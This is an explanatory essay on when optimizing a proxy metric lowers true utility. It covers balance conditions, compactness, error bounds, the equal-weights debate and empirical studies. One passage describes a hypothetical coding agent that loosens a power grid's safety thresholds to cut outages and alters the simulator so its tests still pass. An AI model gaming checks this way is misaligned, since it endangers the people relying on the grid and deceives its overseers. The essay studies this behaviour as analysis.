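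A better reason to expect balance is that returns usually diminish. The post *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can earn a reward at one end of a row of squares but doesn't know which end. If every turn spent at an end is worth the same, the robot should go to the likelier end and stay there, because walking between the ends wastes turns. But if each further turn at the same end is worth even slightly less than the one before, the best policy keeps returning to both ends. The post argues that people fear extreme outcomes because they know their values have diminishing returns but don't build this into their models. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

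Linear returns have the same effect on the robot, which is uncertain about its goal, as on the department, which is dividing a budget. Suppose the feasible states are those where x and y are at least 0 and x + y is at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. The best state puts everything into y, so a proxy of y is harmless, while a proxy of x has an ideal loss of 5. When resource use and utility are both linear, a single-feature proxy is safe if it picks the feature worth the most per unit of resources.

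Diminishing returns make Minimal Balance more likely but don't guarantee it. In the polish example, each further unit of a feature takes more resources than the last, yet it is still right to neglect polish. The condition is plausible in most real cases because only one omitted feature has to be worth raising above the minimum, and a proxy for research, health or welfare may omit dozens.

A positive ideal loss can still be trivial. If polish were worth as much as papers, so that true utility was x + y, the best state would include a little polish and Minimal Balance would hold. But the best state would have a true utility of 3.64, compared with 3.58 from maximizing the count. A department that paid for an inquiry because it knew the ideal loss was positive could gain at most 0.06 in true utility.

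### When the proxy is worse than the status quo

Minimal Balance holds in the original example wherever the department starts. Yet from (2, 2) the count is an improvement, so Minimal Balance can't settle the sign of actual loss. For that Neth proposes a stronger condition, Actual Balance:

*Some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound in the status quo, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the status quo.*

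The proxy optimum has that feature at its lower bound, so the optimum is worse than the status quo and actual proxy loss is positive. Ideal loss is at least as large as actual loss, so it is positive too. Actual Balance also entails Minimal Balance, because a state that maximizes true utility is at least as good as the status quo and so can't have that feature at its lower bound.

For the department, the feature is significance. With no significance, its true utility can be at most 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but fails from (2, 2), where it is 4. If the department starts with equal amounts of papers and significance, the condition holds once each is above 2.12. Reaching that level takes only 8.7 of its 20 units of resources, so a balanced department that wastes more than half its resources can still lose true utility by maximizing its paper count.

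Neither condition needs a cardinal scale, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against the status quo.

Neth argues for Actual Balance by claiming that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. It may be far from optimal, but there is some reason for the way things are, and people who can't measure everything that matters should be wary of changing it radically. Neth illustrates this with Chesterton's fence. In G. K. Chesterton's story, a reformer wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it, but he should first find out why someone put it there.

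The fence story supports less than Actual Balance needs. It gives the reformer a reason to find out what the fence is for, which is closer to a case for investigating than for keeping the status quo for good. He might learn that the fence kept in cattle that died years ago. The story also works best when people chose the present arrangement, or when it has survived some kind of test. A department may instead have drifted into its current habits, or spent the past decade maximizing its paper count. In that last case, the unmentioned features are already at their lower bounds, so Actual Balance fails, and caution about change would preserve the department's focus on paper count.

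Actual Balance can hold even when the status quo isn't good. It can hold in a mediocre department, for example, if the omitted feature is essential, meaning that no amount of anything else makes up for losing it. Neth suggests that significance is essential in this sense, because publishing more papers doesn't help if they have no significance.

How much this matters depends on whether features add up or depend on one another. Suppose the department starts at (1, 1), a very poor position that uses only 4 of its 20 units. If true utility is x + y, it is 2 at the start and 4.25 at the proxy optimum, so optimizing the count more than doubles it. If true utility is x × y, it falls from 1 to 0, because the department has 4.25 papers with zero significance. (The model requires true utility to strictly increase with x, which a product doesn't do when y is zero, but the theorem on unmentioned features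 doesn't use that assumption.) With the product, Actual Balance holds from any start that has some of both features.

So the department should ask whether the best research it could do with no significance at all would be worse than its current research. If the answer is clearly yes, actual loss is positive, and no numerical estimates are needed to conclude this. If more papers can compensate for less significance, the answer depends on how much of its budget the department already uses well.

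### A check with four features

With one mentioned feature and one unmentioned feature, actual loss is positive exactly when Actual Balance holds. With more features, actual loss can be positive even when Actual Balance fails, as in the content recommendation system from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The calculation below is a worked check of the definitions and doesn't come from either paper.

As before, true utility is the sum of advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). A state is feasible if the squares of these four attributes sum to at most 100. Each attribute has a lower bound of zero, and the proxy is A + B.

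If m features share the resources equally and the others are set to zero, each of the m features has a value of 10/√m. Their total is then 10√m, the highest they can reach. The best state therefore has all four features at 5 and a true utility of 20. The proxy optimum has A and B at 7.07 and the other two at zero, so its true utility is 14.14 and the ideal loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine the system starts with a chronological or random ranking, and with high diversity and community well-being. If it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses all 100 units of resources, initial true utility is 16, so actual loss is 1.86.

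Actual Balance requires at least one unmentioned feature without which every state is worse than the status quo. Diversity is not such a feature, because a state with no diversity and the other three features at 5.77 has a true utility of 17.32, compared with 16 for the status quo. The same is true of community well-being, so Actual Balance fails even though maximizing the proxy does harm.

It fails because it considers states that maximizing the proxy would never produce. The state worth 17.32 gives up diversity but keeps plenty of community well-being, while the proxy optimum gives up both. A weaker condition is therefore enough:

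*Every feasible state in which all unmentioned features are at their lower bounds together is worse than the status quo.*

The proxy optimum is such a state, so actual loss is positive whenever this condition holds. In this example, the best state without diversity or community well-being is worth 14.14, so the condition holds for any starting state worth more than that. Actual Balance holds only for starting states worth more than 17.32.

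| Status quo (A, B, C, D) | True utility | Actual Balance | Weaker condition | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 | Holds | Holds | 3.86 |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | Fails | Holds | 1.86 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | Fails | Fails | −2.14 |

The weaker condition is also closer to how people think about a metric. A designer may believe that users could do without either diverse content or a thriving community as long as they had the other, and still be sure that losing both would be worse than the present ranking. Neth's version requires a feature that is indispensable by itself, and such a feature is likely to be rarer when there are more features.

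Even the weaker condition isn't necessary for actual loss to be positive. It compares the status quo with the best state that neglects diversity and well-being, but maximizing a proxy may not lead to that state if the proxy also weights revenue and engagement wrongly. If the proxy is A + 3B, maximizing it gives A = 3.16 and B = 9.49, with a true utility of 12.65. If the status quo has a true utility of 13, as (1, 1, 5.5, 5.5) does, actual loss is 0.35, even though the condition fails because 13 is below the best state's 14.14. When the proxy ranks values of the mentioned features the way true utility does, as A + B does here, the condition holds exactly when actual loss is positive.

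### Compactness and arbitrarily costly optimization

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had a different condition for when maximizing a proxy is harmful, which Neth calls Compactness. The condition is that, for every level v of true utility, the set of affordable states with true utility of at least v is compact, which here means closed and bounded. The set can include states where features fall below their lower bounds. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches states that are unaffordable or worse than v.

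According to the theorem, Compactness holds if and only if optimizing any proxy that omits features can become "arbitrarily costly". This means that for any level v, true utility eventually falls to v or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough for that v.

One half of the theorem follows quickly from the result on unmentioned features. If the set of feasible states worth at least v is bounded, significance has a lowest value in that set. If the lower bound of significance is below that value, maximizing the count drives significance down to its bound and takes the department outside the set. The final state is feasible, so it must be worth less than v. For the other half, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is unbounded for some v, they can construct a proxy that someone could pursue indefinitely while true utility keeps returning to at least v.

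The department's example satisfies Compactness. Papers and significance can each be at most log₂ 20, about 4.32, so if their sum is at least v, neither can be below v − 4.32. Suppose significance could be negative because some papers mislead their readers. Optimizing the count would then bring true utility below 4 only if the lower bound of significance were under about −0.26. The bound would have to be under −4.32 for true utility to fall below zero, and under −104.32 for it to fall below −100.

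Compactness fails in the linear example, where a state is feasible if x + y is at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Maximizing y trades each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so lowering the bound on x raises true utility. Maximizing x instead would reduce true utility without limit as the bound on y fell, but the theorem requires this of every proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee Compactness. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarizes research on AI alignment, explains them without the calculus: the cost and benefit of raising a feature don't depend on the levels of the other features, every extra unit costs at least some fixed positive amount, and the benefit of further units shrinks towards zero. Compactness can also hold when these conditions aren't met. It holds in the department's example, even though an extra unit of a feature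 costs almost nothing when the feature is very low.

Neth has two objections to using Compactness to explain why proxies fail. One is that Compactness doesn't show that maximizing a proxy does any harm under the existing lower bounds. Compactness holds when the department starts at (2, 2), but maximizing the count raises the department's utility from 4 to 4.25 because significance can't fall below zero.

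A higher floor helps even more. If the university enforced a minimum significance of 3, a department at (3, 3) that maximized its count would move to 3.58 papers, which would raise true utility by 0.58 to 6.58. Ideal loss would shrink from 2.40 to 0.06. The university would have to recognize work that fell below the standard, which may be hard even though it doesn't require knowing exactly how significant each paper was.

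The other objection is that Compactness excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. If every state is worth at least v, then the set of affordable states worth at least v includes all affordable states, and it is unbounded because the department can always afford less of something. Yet a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks states the same way but always lies between 0 and 1. The best state is now worth 0.999, the status quo (3, 3) 0.998 and the proxy optimum 0.986. Both losses are still positive and both balance conditions still hold, but Compactness fails. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, which is another reason not to require one.

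Neither objection undermines the theorem. A theorem about unlimited losses has to exclude functions where true utility has a lowest level. But Neth is right that whether losses can be unlimited is the wrong question for a department deciding whether to count papers. The department would be worse off with a utility of 4.25 than with 6, whether or not some other set of lower bounds would have taken it to −100.

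The content recommendation system illustrates Neth's point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the fall in true utility in this example to their theorem. But if the squares of the four features sum to at most 100, no feature can be below −10, and their sum can't be below −20, whatever the lower bounds are. The example also satisfies the model's assumptions only when the lower bounds are zero or higher, because the square of a negative number shrinks as the number rises. So optimization can't cause an arbitrarily large loss in this example. A simpler explanation for the fall from (1, 1, 7, 7) is that the system starts with plenty of diversity and community well-being, and optimizing the proxy reduces both.

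Cross and colleagues define a kind of catastrophe that makes sense for bounded utility. A proxy is η-catastrophic if, as optimization gets stronger, expected true utility ends up no higher than η, whatever the starting point and the method of optimization. The level η can be anything from the lowest feasible true utility up to, but not including, the highest. Ideal loss is then at least the highest feasible true utility minus η. By this definition the paper count is 4.25-catastrophic, even though a department that starts at (2, 2) gains from optimizing it. Cross and colleagues call a proxy simply catastrophic only when η is the lowest feasible level.

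Optimizing a proxy can also leave utility below its starting point in a model with bounded utility and no list of features. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) keeps the true reward between −1 and 1 and compares two ways of acting without knowing it. A robot that moves at random falls over and does no harm. A highly capable robot that pursues a goal unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world to suit that goal, with much worse results. When the gap between these results is large, a proxy must contain a lot of information about the true reward before maximizing it is safe. It needs at least D/p bits, where D grows as the safety threshold rises above what an unrelated goal would achieve, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

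Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an unrelated goal is 0.001, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is prohibitive, because fully describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case it couldn't achieve some of them. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that p would stay about as small. The information a safe proxy needs therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are and how much the value of one reveals about the value of others, both of which the theorem takes as given.

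One of their examples also fits Neth's model. A coding agent manages the software for an energy grid, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid's safety margin is an unmentioned feature, and the agent gives it up for a better score. Actual Balance holds if the grid has some margin now and no reduction in routine outages could make up for losing it.

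## Bounding the size of the loss from errors in the proxy

Minimal Balance and Actual Balance can show that a loss is positive, but not whether it is large enough to matter. The size of the loss depends on how wrong the proxy is and which states it is wrong about. If we treat the proxy as an estimate of true utility in the same units, its error at a state s is û(s) − u(s), which is positive when the proxy overestimates the state's utility.

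### Overestimates and underestimates

Cross and colleagues give an example with four states. Two trains are approaching a junction, and an automated controller can send each one straight on or make it turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both turn they crash. The controller maximizes a proxy that assigns the correct utility to every state except the crash.

| State | True utility | Proxy | Error |
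|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |

The controller crashes the trains, so ideal loss is 0.9. If the status quo is the state in which only train 2 turns, actual loss is 0.7. Three of the four scores are exactly right, but this does not limit the loss.

An error of nearly the same size in the other direction would have caused a much smaller loss. If the proxy scored the crash correctly but gave the best state 0 instead of 0.9, the controller would make train 2 turn, and ideal loss would be 0.2.

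Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that explains the difference. Their subject is how to choose a course of action from a fixed set of past observations, but the bound holds for any options, any true utility and any proxy:

ℓ₁ ≤ minₛ {[max u − u(s)] + [u(s) − û(s)]} + maxₛ {û(s) − u(s)}.

The minimum is small if there is at least one nearly optimal state that the proxy does not underestimate by much, even if it greatly underestimates all the others. The last term, the largest overestimate of any state, is small only if the proxy overestimates no state by much.

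The proof is short. In the minimum, u(s) cancels and leaves max u − û(s), which is smallest at the proxy optimum, s*. Ideal loss itself is exactly

ℓ₁ = [max u − û(s*)] + [û(s*) − u(s*)],

and the bound replaces the error at s* with the largest overestimate anywhere. It is therefore exact whenever the proxy optimum is also the most overestimated state. At the junction it gives 0.9 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.9.

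If the proxy differs from utility by at most e in every state, ideal loss is at most 2e. The state with the highest utility has a proxy score of at least max u − e. Any state that maximizes the proxy scores at least as high, and its utility is at least its score minus e, so its utility is at least max u − 2e.

Buckman and colleagues show that no smaller bound would hold in general. In their example one option is worth 0, another is worth 1, and the proxy gives both a score of 1. If the decision maker picks the worthless one, the loss and the bound are both 1. (The paper breaks the tie the other way, which must be a slip, because the loss would then be zero.)

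Underestimates can also cause loss. The department's paper count, x, never overestimates true utility, x + y, because significance can't be negative. But it scores the best feasible state at 3.32 when that state is worth 6.64, and it underestimates every other good state too. The largest overestimate is zero, and the bound is 6.64 − 4.25, which is the whole ideal loss of 2.40.

Unlike the loss, the bound depends on the proxy's units. If the department counts its papers in dozens, the highest score is 0.35 and the bound rises to 6.29. Such a bound is informative only if the proxy is a serious attempt to estimate true utility.

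Similar steps, which Buckman and colleagues don't take, give an equation for actual loss:

ℓ₂ = [û(s*) − u(s*)] + [u(s₀) − û(s₀)] − [û(s*) − û(s₀)].

Actual loss is the overestimate at the proxy optimum, plus the underestimate at the status quo, minus the rise in the proxy, which the department can observe. In the example, the overestimate is zero. If the status quo is (2, 2), the count rises by 2.25 and the underestimate is 2, so the department gains 0.25. If the status quo is (3, 3), the count rises by only 1.25 and the underestimate is 3, so the department loses 1.75. If no error can exceed e, a rise of more than 2e guarantees an improvement.

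### Why accuracy on average is not enough

A designer might try to exclude bad proxies by testing how often they match true utility. Cross and colleagues ask how strict such a test would have to be. In their simplest model, there are finitely many states, and the proxy and true utility both range from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best. A proxy passes if it disagrees with true utility in at most a fraction β of the states. As before, a proxy is catastrophic if optimizing it always leads to the worst feasible state.

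If no state is worth exactly 1 and the states aren't all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states, because one wrong score can make a proxy catastrophic, as at the junction. A test that excludes every catastrophic proxy must therefore allow no errors. For example, twenty switches with two settings each have over a million combinations, so a catastrophic proxy could pass even a test that allows only one wrong score in a million.

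The requirement is looser when some states are perfect (worth exactly 1). If m states are perfect and true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass only when β is at least (m + 1)/N. Such a proxy must raise the score of a worst state and lower the score of every perfect one. Otherwise a perfect state would tie for the highest score, and the optimizer might choose it.

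The optimizer might equally choose the worst state in a tie, so a single error can still produce the largest possible ideal loss. The result also depends on the proxy having a maximum of 1. If a proxy could score the crash at 1.1, one error would again be enough to cause that loss.

Tolerating small errors while limiting large ones doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their models, the states fill a line, a square or a higher-dimensional box, and true utility and the proxy are both continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A tester samples states at random and accepts the proxy if the probability of an error larger than α is less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes this test. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a thin spike to true utility at its worst state, along with some smaller changes. The tester almost never samples the spike,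 but an optimizer selects its peak. The average error can be arbitrarily close to zero while ideal loss is 1.

Limiting how quickly the error can change between states would rule out very thin spikes, but this helps less as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the error can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. On a line of length 1, a spike of height 1 would produce errors above 0.5 over at least 5% of the line, so a tester would soon find it. In a ten-dimensional box with sides of length 1, errors above 0.5 could be confined to less than a trillionth of the volume.

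These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues concede that their spike is unnatural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. They would need a probability distribution over proxies to say how likely a catastrophe is. They suggest one that favours simple functions, because machine learning seems to favour them, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

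Large overestimates can also arise by chance. Buckman and colleagues imagine 1,000 options, of which the first succeeds 99% of the time and the other 999 succeed 1% of the time. The decision maker has seen 10,000 trials of the first option and one trial of each of the others, and picks the option with the highest observed success rate. About ten of the bad options will have succeeded in their only trial, giving them an observed success rate of 100%. The good option will almost certainly have failed at least once. The decision maker therefore almost always picks a bad option and loses 0.98, although the expected size of the error is only about 0.02 per option.

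They propose pessimism, which here means picking the option with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate. One success in one trial is compatible with a very low success rate, so the cautious estimate is close to zero for a bad option and close to 0.99 for the good one. A decision maker who averaged over the possible success rates would also discount a single success. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would achieve nothing, because it would lower the largest overestimate and raise the other term of the bound by the same amount.

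Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble this example, because bad ways to act far outnumber good ones and there is little evidence about most of them. This is plausible for a robot choosing among millions of possible routines, but much less so for a manager choosing between three familiar suppliers, because the manager has few options to overestimate and plenty of evidence about each.

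A correlation between proxy and true utility is another kind of average, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove what it guarantees. If the correlation under ordinary behaviour is r, optimization is sure to improve on that behaviour when the proxy rises, in standard deviations, by more than

√((1 − r²) χ²),

where χ² is a measure of how far the optimized behaviour departs from the ordinary kind.

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee weakens quickly as optimization favours states that are rarer in ordinary behaviour. Suppose optimization always leads to one particular state. If that state makes up 1% of ordinary behaviour, χ² is 99 and the proxy must rise by 4.3 standard deviations. If it makes up a millionth, the proxy must rise by 436 standard deviations. If the state never occurs in ordinary behaviour, the theorem doesn't apply, and the correlation places no limit on the loss.

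### Proxies that include every feature

A tradeoff proxy increases with every feature, so its optimum is on the frontier, the set of states where no feature could rise without another falling. The optimum can be anywhere on the frontier. If the department knows only that its proxy includes everything that matters, it can conclude only that ideal loss is at most the difference between the highest and lowest true utility on the frontier.

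The department's frontier runs from all significance and no papers to all papers and no significance. True utility is lowest at the two ends, where it is 4.25, so ideal loss could still be as high as 2.40, the same as for the paper count alone. A proxy that gives papers at least 19 times the weight of significance has this loss, because optimizing it leads to a state with no significance.

Moderate mistakes in the weights cause a much smaller loss. If the department weights papers twice as heavily as significance, it ends up with 3.74 papers and a significance of 2.74. True utility is then 6.47, so the ideal loss is only 0.17, and the department gains 0.47 even if it starts from (3, 3).

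A proxy that includes every feature can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state is better than each other feasible state on some features and worse on others. Cross and colleagues think this is possible but unnatural. It can't happen in the department's example, because (0, 0) is worse than every state on the frontier and no better on any feature.

### The cost of wrong weights

With a specific utility function, the loss from wrong weights can be calculated exactly. Suppose a household divides its budget among several goods, and its true utility is

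u = Σ wⱼ ln fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the share of the budget spent on good j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. An extra pound spent on a good is worth less the more the household already spends on it. The best policy is to spend in proportion to the weights, so that fⱼ = wⱼ. Moving a little money between goods then gains exactly as much on one as it loses on the other.

If the household maximizes a proxy with weights vⱼ instead, it spends in proportion to those. Its ideal loss is

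ℓ₁ = Σ wⱼ ln(wⱼ/vⱼ).

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true shares from the proxy shares. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence of the true shares from the household's present shares is the attainable gain, and the actual loss is the proxy's divergence minus that gain. Optimizing the proxy is better than doing nothing only if the proxy shares are closer to the true shares, by this measure, than the present shares are.

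The table assumes that two goods matter equally, so the true shares are (0.5, 0.5), and that the household now spends (0.3, 0.7).

| Proxy shares | Ideal loss | Actual loss | Budget cut as bad as the ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | −0.067 | 2% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.511 | 0.424 | 40% |
| (1, 0) | No limit | No limit | 100% |

The last column gives the loss in money. A household that spends by the shares (0.9, 0.1) is as badly off as one that divides its money correctly but has 40% less to spend.

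This also determines how much the household should pay to learn the true weights. If the alternative is the proxy (0.6, 0.4), it should pay up to 2% of its budget. If the alternatives are the proxy (0.9, 0.1) and the status quo, the status quo is better, and the household should pay up to 8%.

Small errors cost roughly their square. When each vⱼ is close to wⱼ, ideal loss is about

½ Σ (vⱼ − wⱼ)²/wⱼ.

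For (0.6, 0.4) this gives a loss of 0.020, as before. For (0.51, 0.49), where the error is a tenth as large, it gives 0.0002, which is a hundredth as large. The loss shrinks faster than the error because utility is flat at its maximum, so a small step away from the best shares barely changes it. The rule is inaccurate for large errors. For (0.9, 0.1) it underestimates the loss, giving 0.32 when the true figure is 0.511.

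Buckman and colleagues' bound is useless here. Even the mild proxy (0.6, 0.4) overestimates without limit the utility of states where the household spends almost nothing on the second good. The household never chooses those states, because the proxy still assigns them very low utility, though not as low as their true utility. The bound includes these overestimates because it uses the largest error over all states, even though only the error at the proxy optimum matters in this case.

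Leaving out a good is far worse than misjudging its weight. If the proxy omits a good that matters at all, the household spends nothing on it, and utility falls without limit. Including a worthless good causes only a limited loss. A household that cares about only one good but spends 10% of its budget on a worthless one loses 0.105 in utility, the same as if its budget had been cut by 10%.

The loss can be unlimited because the logarithm makes every good essential, but it grows slowly as a good's share of the budget shrinks. Suppose a good deserves 1% of the budget. A proxy that gives it 0.1% causes a loss of only 0.014, and one that gives it a millionth of the budget causes a loss of 0.08. Leaving the good out entirely is a disaster if it is something like water, but not if the household can live without it.

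The department's example is a version of this model. Papers require 2ˣ resources, so x is the base-2 logarithm of the resources devoted to papers. Significance is related to its resources in the same way. The best split is (0.5, 0.5), and maximizing the count gives (0.95, 0.05). The divergence between these splits, converted to the department's units, is 2.40. The loss is finite only because significance has a lower bound.

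### The dispute over equal weights

Someone who knows which features matter, but not how much, can weight them equally, as in Neth's example of maximizing x + y. Psychologists argued in the 1970s about how much is lost by doing this. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that, under very general conditions, equal weights can replace the coefficients of a regression with almost no loss of accuracy.

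Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, supports this view with data on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom faculty members rated some time after admission. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated with those ratings at 0.48. A sum with regression weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half correlated at 0.38, and the admissions committee's judgments correlated at 0.19. Estimating weights from a small sample introduces errors that equal weights avoid.

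The mathematical reason is that weighted sums of the same variables tend to be correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes notes that the result seems to hold as long as the variables aren't negatively correlated.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, replies that in real decisions the attributes usually are negatively correlated. An admissions committee can easily choose between an applicant with high scores and high grades and an applicant with neither. The hard choices are between an applicant with better scores and one with better grades. Once the decision maker sets aside every option that is worse than another in all respects, the remaining options lie on the frontier, where a gain in one attribute means a loss in another. When there are only two attributes, ranking these options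 by one exactly reverses their ranking by the other.

McClelland represents the frontier by curves of the form x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1, with each attribute running from 0 to 1. When a is close to 1, the curve is nearly a straight line and the tradeoff is severe. When a is 8, the tradeoff is so weak that one option scores 0.92 on both attributes.

| Tradeoff | Correlation between attributes | Least share of the maximum utility that equal weights can keep |
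|---|---|---|
| Severe (a = 1.1) | Close to −1 | 53% |
| Moderate (a = 2) | −0.93 | 71% |
| Weak (a = 8) | −0.73 | 92% |

The lowest shares occur when only one of the attributes really matters. Suppose instead that the tradeoff is moderate and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights then explain only 12.4% of the variation in the true value of the options on the frontier, but they lead to choosing the option (0.71, 0.71), which has 90% of the maximum utility. McClelland recognizes that correlation is the wrong measure for a choice, because the decision maker needs only one good option, not an accurate ranking of all of them.

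Even the 90% figure depends on where the scale begins. McClelland sets zero at an imaginary option that has the lowest score on both attributes and isn't on the frontier. The worst option on the frontier is worth 0.25, the best is worth 0.79, and the one chosen with equal weights is worth 0.71. Equal weights therefore lose about 15% of the range between the worst and best options on the frontier.

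Getting the order of importance wrong is much worse. Reversing the weights, to 0.25 and 0.75, loses 40% of the maximum utility. The loss is usually small if the order is right. With a moderate tradeoff and a true weight of 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the maximum. This fits the square rule for a curved frontier. The rule fails when the frontier is straight or there are only a few options, because a small error in the weights can then move the choice from one end to the other.

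Equal weights can lose more utility when there are more attributes. With a moderate tradeoff, McClelland's formula implies that equal weights keep half of the maximum utility if only one of four attributes matters, and 35% if only one of eight does. These are extreme cases, since someone who lists eight attributes presumably cares about more than one.

McClelland also reports a case with real weights, which the Automobile Club of Southern California had assigned to 11 attributes of cars. By those weights, the best of 24 cars scored 68, while the one that equal weights selected scored 59, a loss of 13%. Rank weights, which give the most important attribute a weight of 11, the next 10 and so on, selected the best car. This case was chosen to make a point, so finding out how common such losses are requires studies of applied decision models.

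The two sides disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. A university that admits dozens of students will take many who are worse than some other applicant in every respect, so agreement across the whole pool matters. A buyer who wants one car needs only the best option on the frontier. The Oregon variables are also evidence about a single outcome, future success, whereas a car's price and safety both matter to the buyer in themselves.

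Dawes and McClelland discuss the Denver police's choice of handgun ammunition in the 1970s. The police wanted bullets that would stop an attacker from firing back, and their critics wanted bullets that caused less injury. Nobody could agree on how much weight to give each goal, so the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed equal weights.

McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could be best under any weighting. They score (1, 0), (0.28, 0.86) and (0, 1) on scales from 0 to 1 for stopping power and avoiding injury. With equal weights, the middle one is best. If the true weight on stopping power were 0.7, the first bullet would be best, with a utility of 0.70. The middle one would have a utility of 0.45, so choosing it would give the city only 65% of the maximum.

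Dawes counts the same decision as a success. The bullet that the city adopted had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause injury, so it was an improvement whatever the true weights were, as long as both were positive. Actual loss was negative even if ideal loss was large, and the city could know this without settling the argument about weights. But the city was lucky that the old bullet was not on the frontier. If it had been, any change would have made one attribute worse, and whether the change was an improvement would have depended on the weights.

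## What studies have measured

McClelland could calculate Denver's possible loss because every bullet had a score for stopping power and another for injury. People seldom have such scores for what they care about. To measure actual loss, a study needs a stand-in for true utility that people trust more than the proxy, measured at the status quo and again after someone has optimized the proxy. To measure ideal loss, it also needs an estimate of the stand-in's best attainable value. That estimate is usually the best result anyone has found, so if a better one exists, the study underestimates ideal loss, though its figure for actual loss doesn't change.

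### Removing objectives from real decision models

Decision analysts often score each option on a list of objectives, weight the scores and add them up. *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Kusumastuti and John, 2024) removed some objectives from models of this kind in fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. It compared the reduced models with the full ones, which served as true utility, and recorded whether the top choice stayed the same, how much value was lost if it changed, and how much the ranking of the options changed. The value lost is an ideal loss, because it compares the reduced model's choice with the best option under the full model. The study doesn't measure actual loss, because none of its three measures involves a status quo.

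The harm varied greatly between applications. It depended mainly on how the objectives were correlated, how close and how spread out the options were, and how unequal the weights were. In an invented example, an agency chooses between two power plans, giving equal weight to cost and wildlife. Plan A scores 0.9 on cost and 0.2 on wildlife, and plan B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the agency's model omits wildlife, the agency picks A, even though B scores higher overall.

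| Version of the example | Value of A | Value of B | Ideal loss from omitting wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Wildlife scores swapped, so A is better on both | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B nearly the same as A (0.85 and 0.30) | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.025 |
| Wildlife has a weight of only 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wildlife has a weight of 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The second row shows that a simplified model does little harm when the objectives are positively correlated, the same effect behind Dawes and McClelland's disagreement over equal weights. The last two rows show why, with unequal weights, an omission can be harmless or do great harm, depending on which objective is missing. Large omissions are realistic. Kusumastuti and John cite experiments in which people listed fewer than half of the objectives they later recognized as important.

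A model can also include an objective but measure it indirectly. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, had people assess pollution control policies that differed first in cost and the illness pollution would cause, and then in cost and the level of emissions. The first answers served as people's true utility, and expected utility theory then determined how much weight they should give to emissions.

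Nearly everyone in the study gave emissions too much weight. Fischer and colleagues described the bias as large and found that it led to a substantial loss of expected utility in a simulated policy decision. This loss, which comes from a wrong weight rather than an omission, is also an ideal loss because it is measured by comparing the decision people made using emissions with the one their own values would support.

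Fischer and colleagues tested three explanations, and the one that fitted best was that people rely on a general feeling about how important health is compared with money, rather than a clear idea of how much money a given cut in emissions is worth. Suppose someone would pay £100 million to eliminate an illness, and halving emissions would prevent a tenth of the cases. If every case matters equally, halving emissions is worth £10 million to them. Someone who thinks only that health matters more than money might support a scheme that halves emissions for £60 million.

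### Launch decisions at online services

Online services test proxies on a much larger scale. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its product to a random group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. The company ultimately wants to raise its "north star metric", such as the number of subscribers who stay. That metric often responds too slowly or too weakly for a short test to detect, so the company launches the new version if a proxy, such as clicks, goes up, and otherwise keeps the old one.

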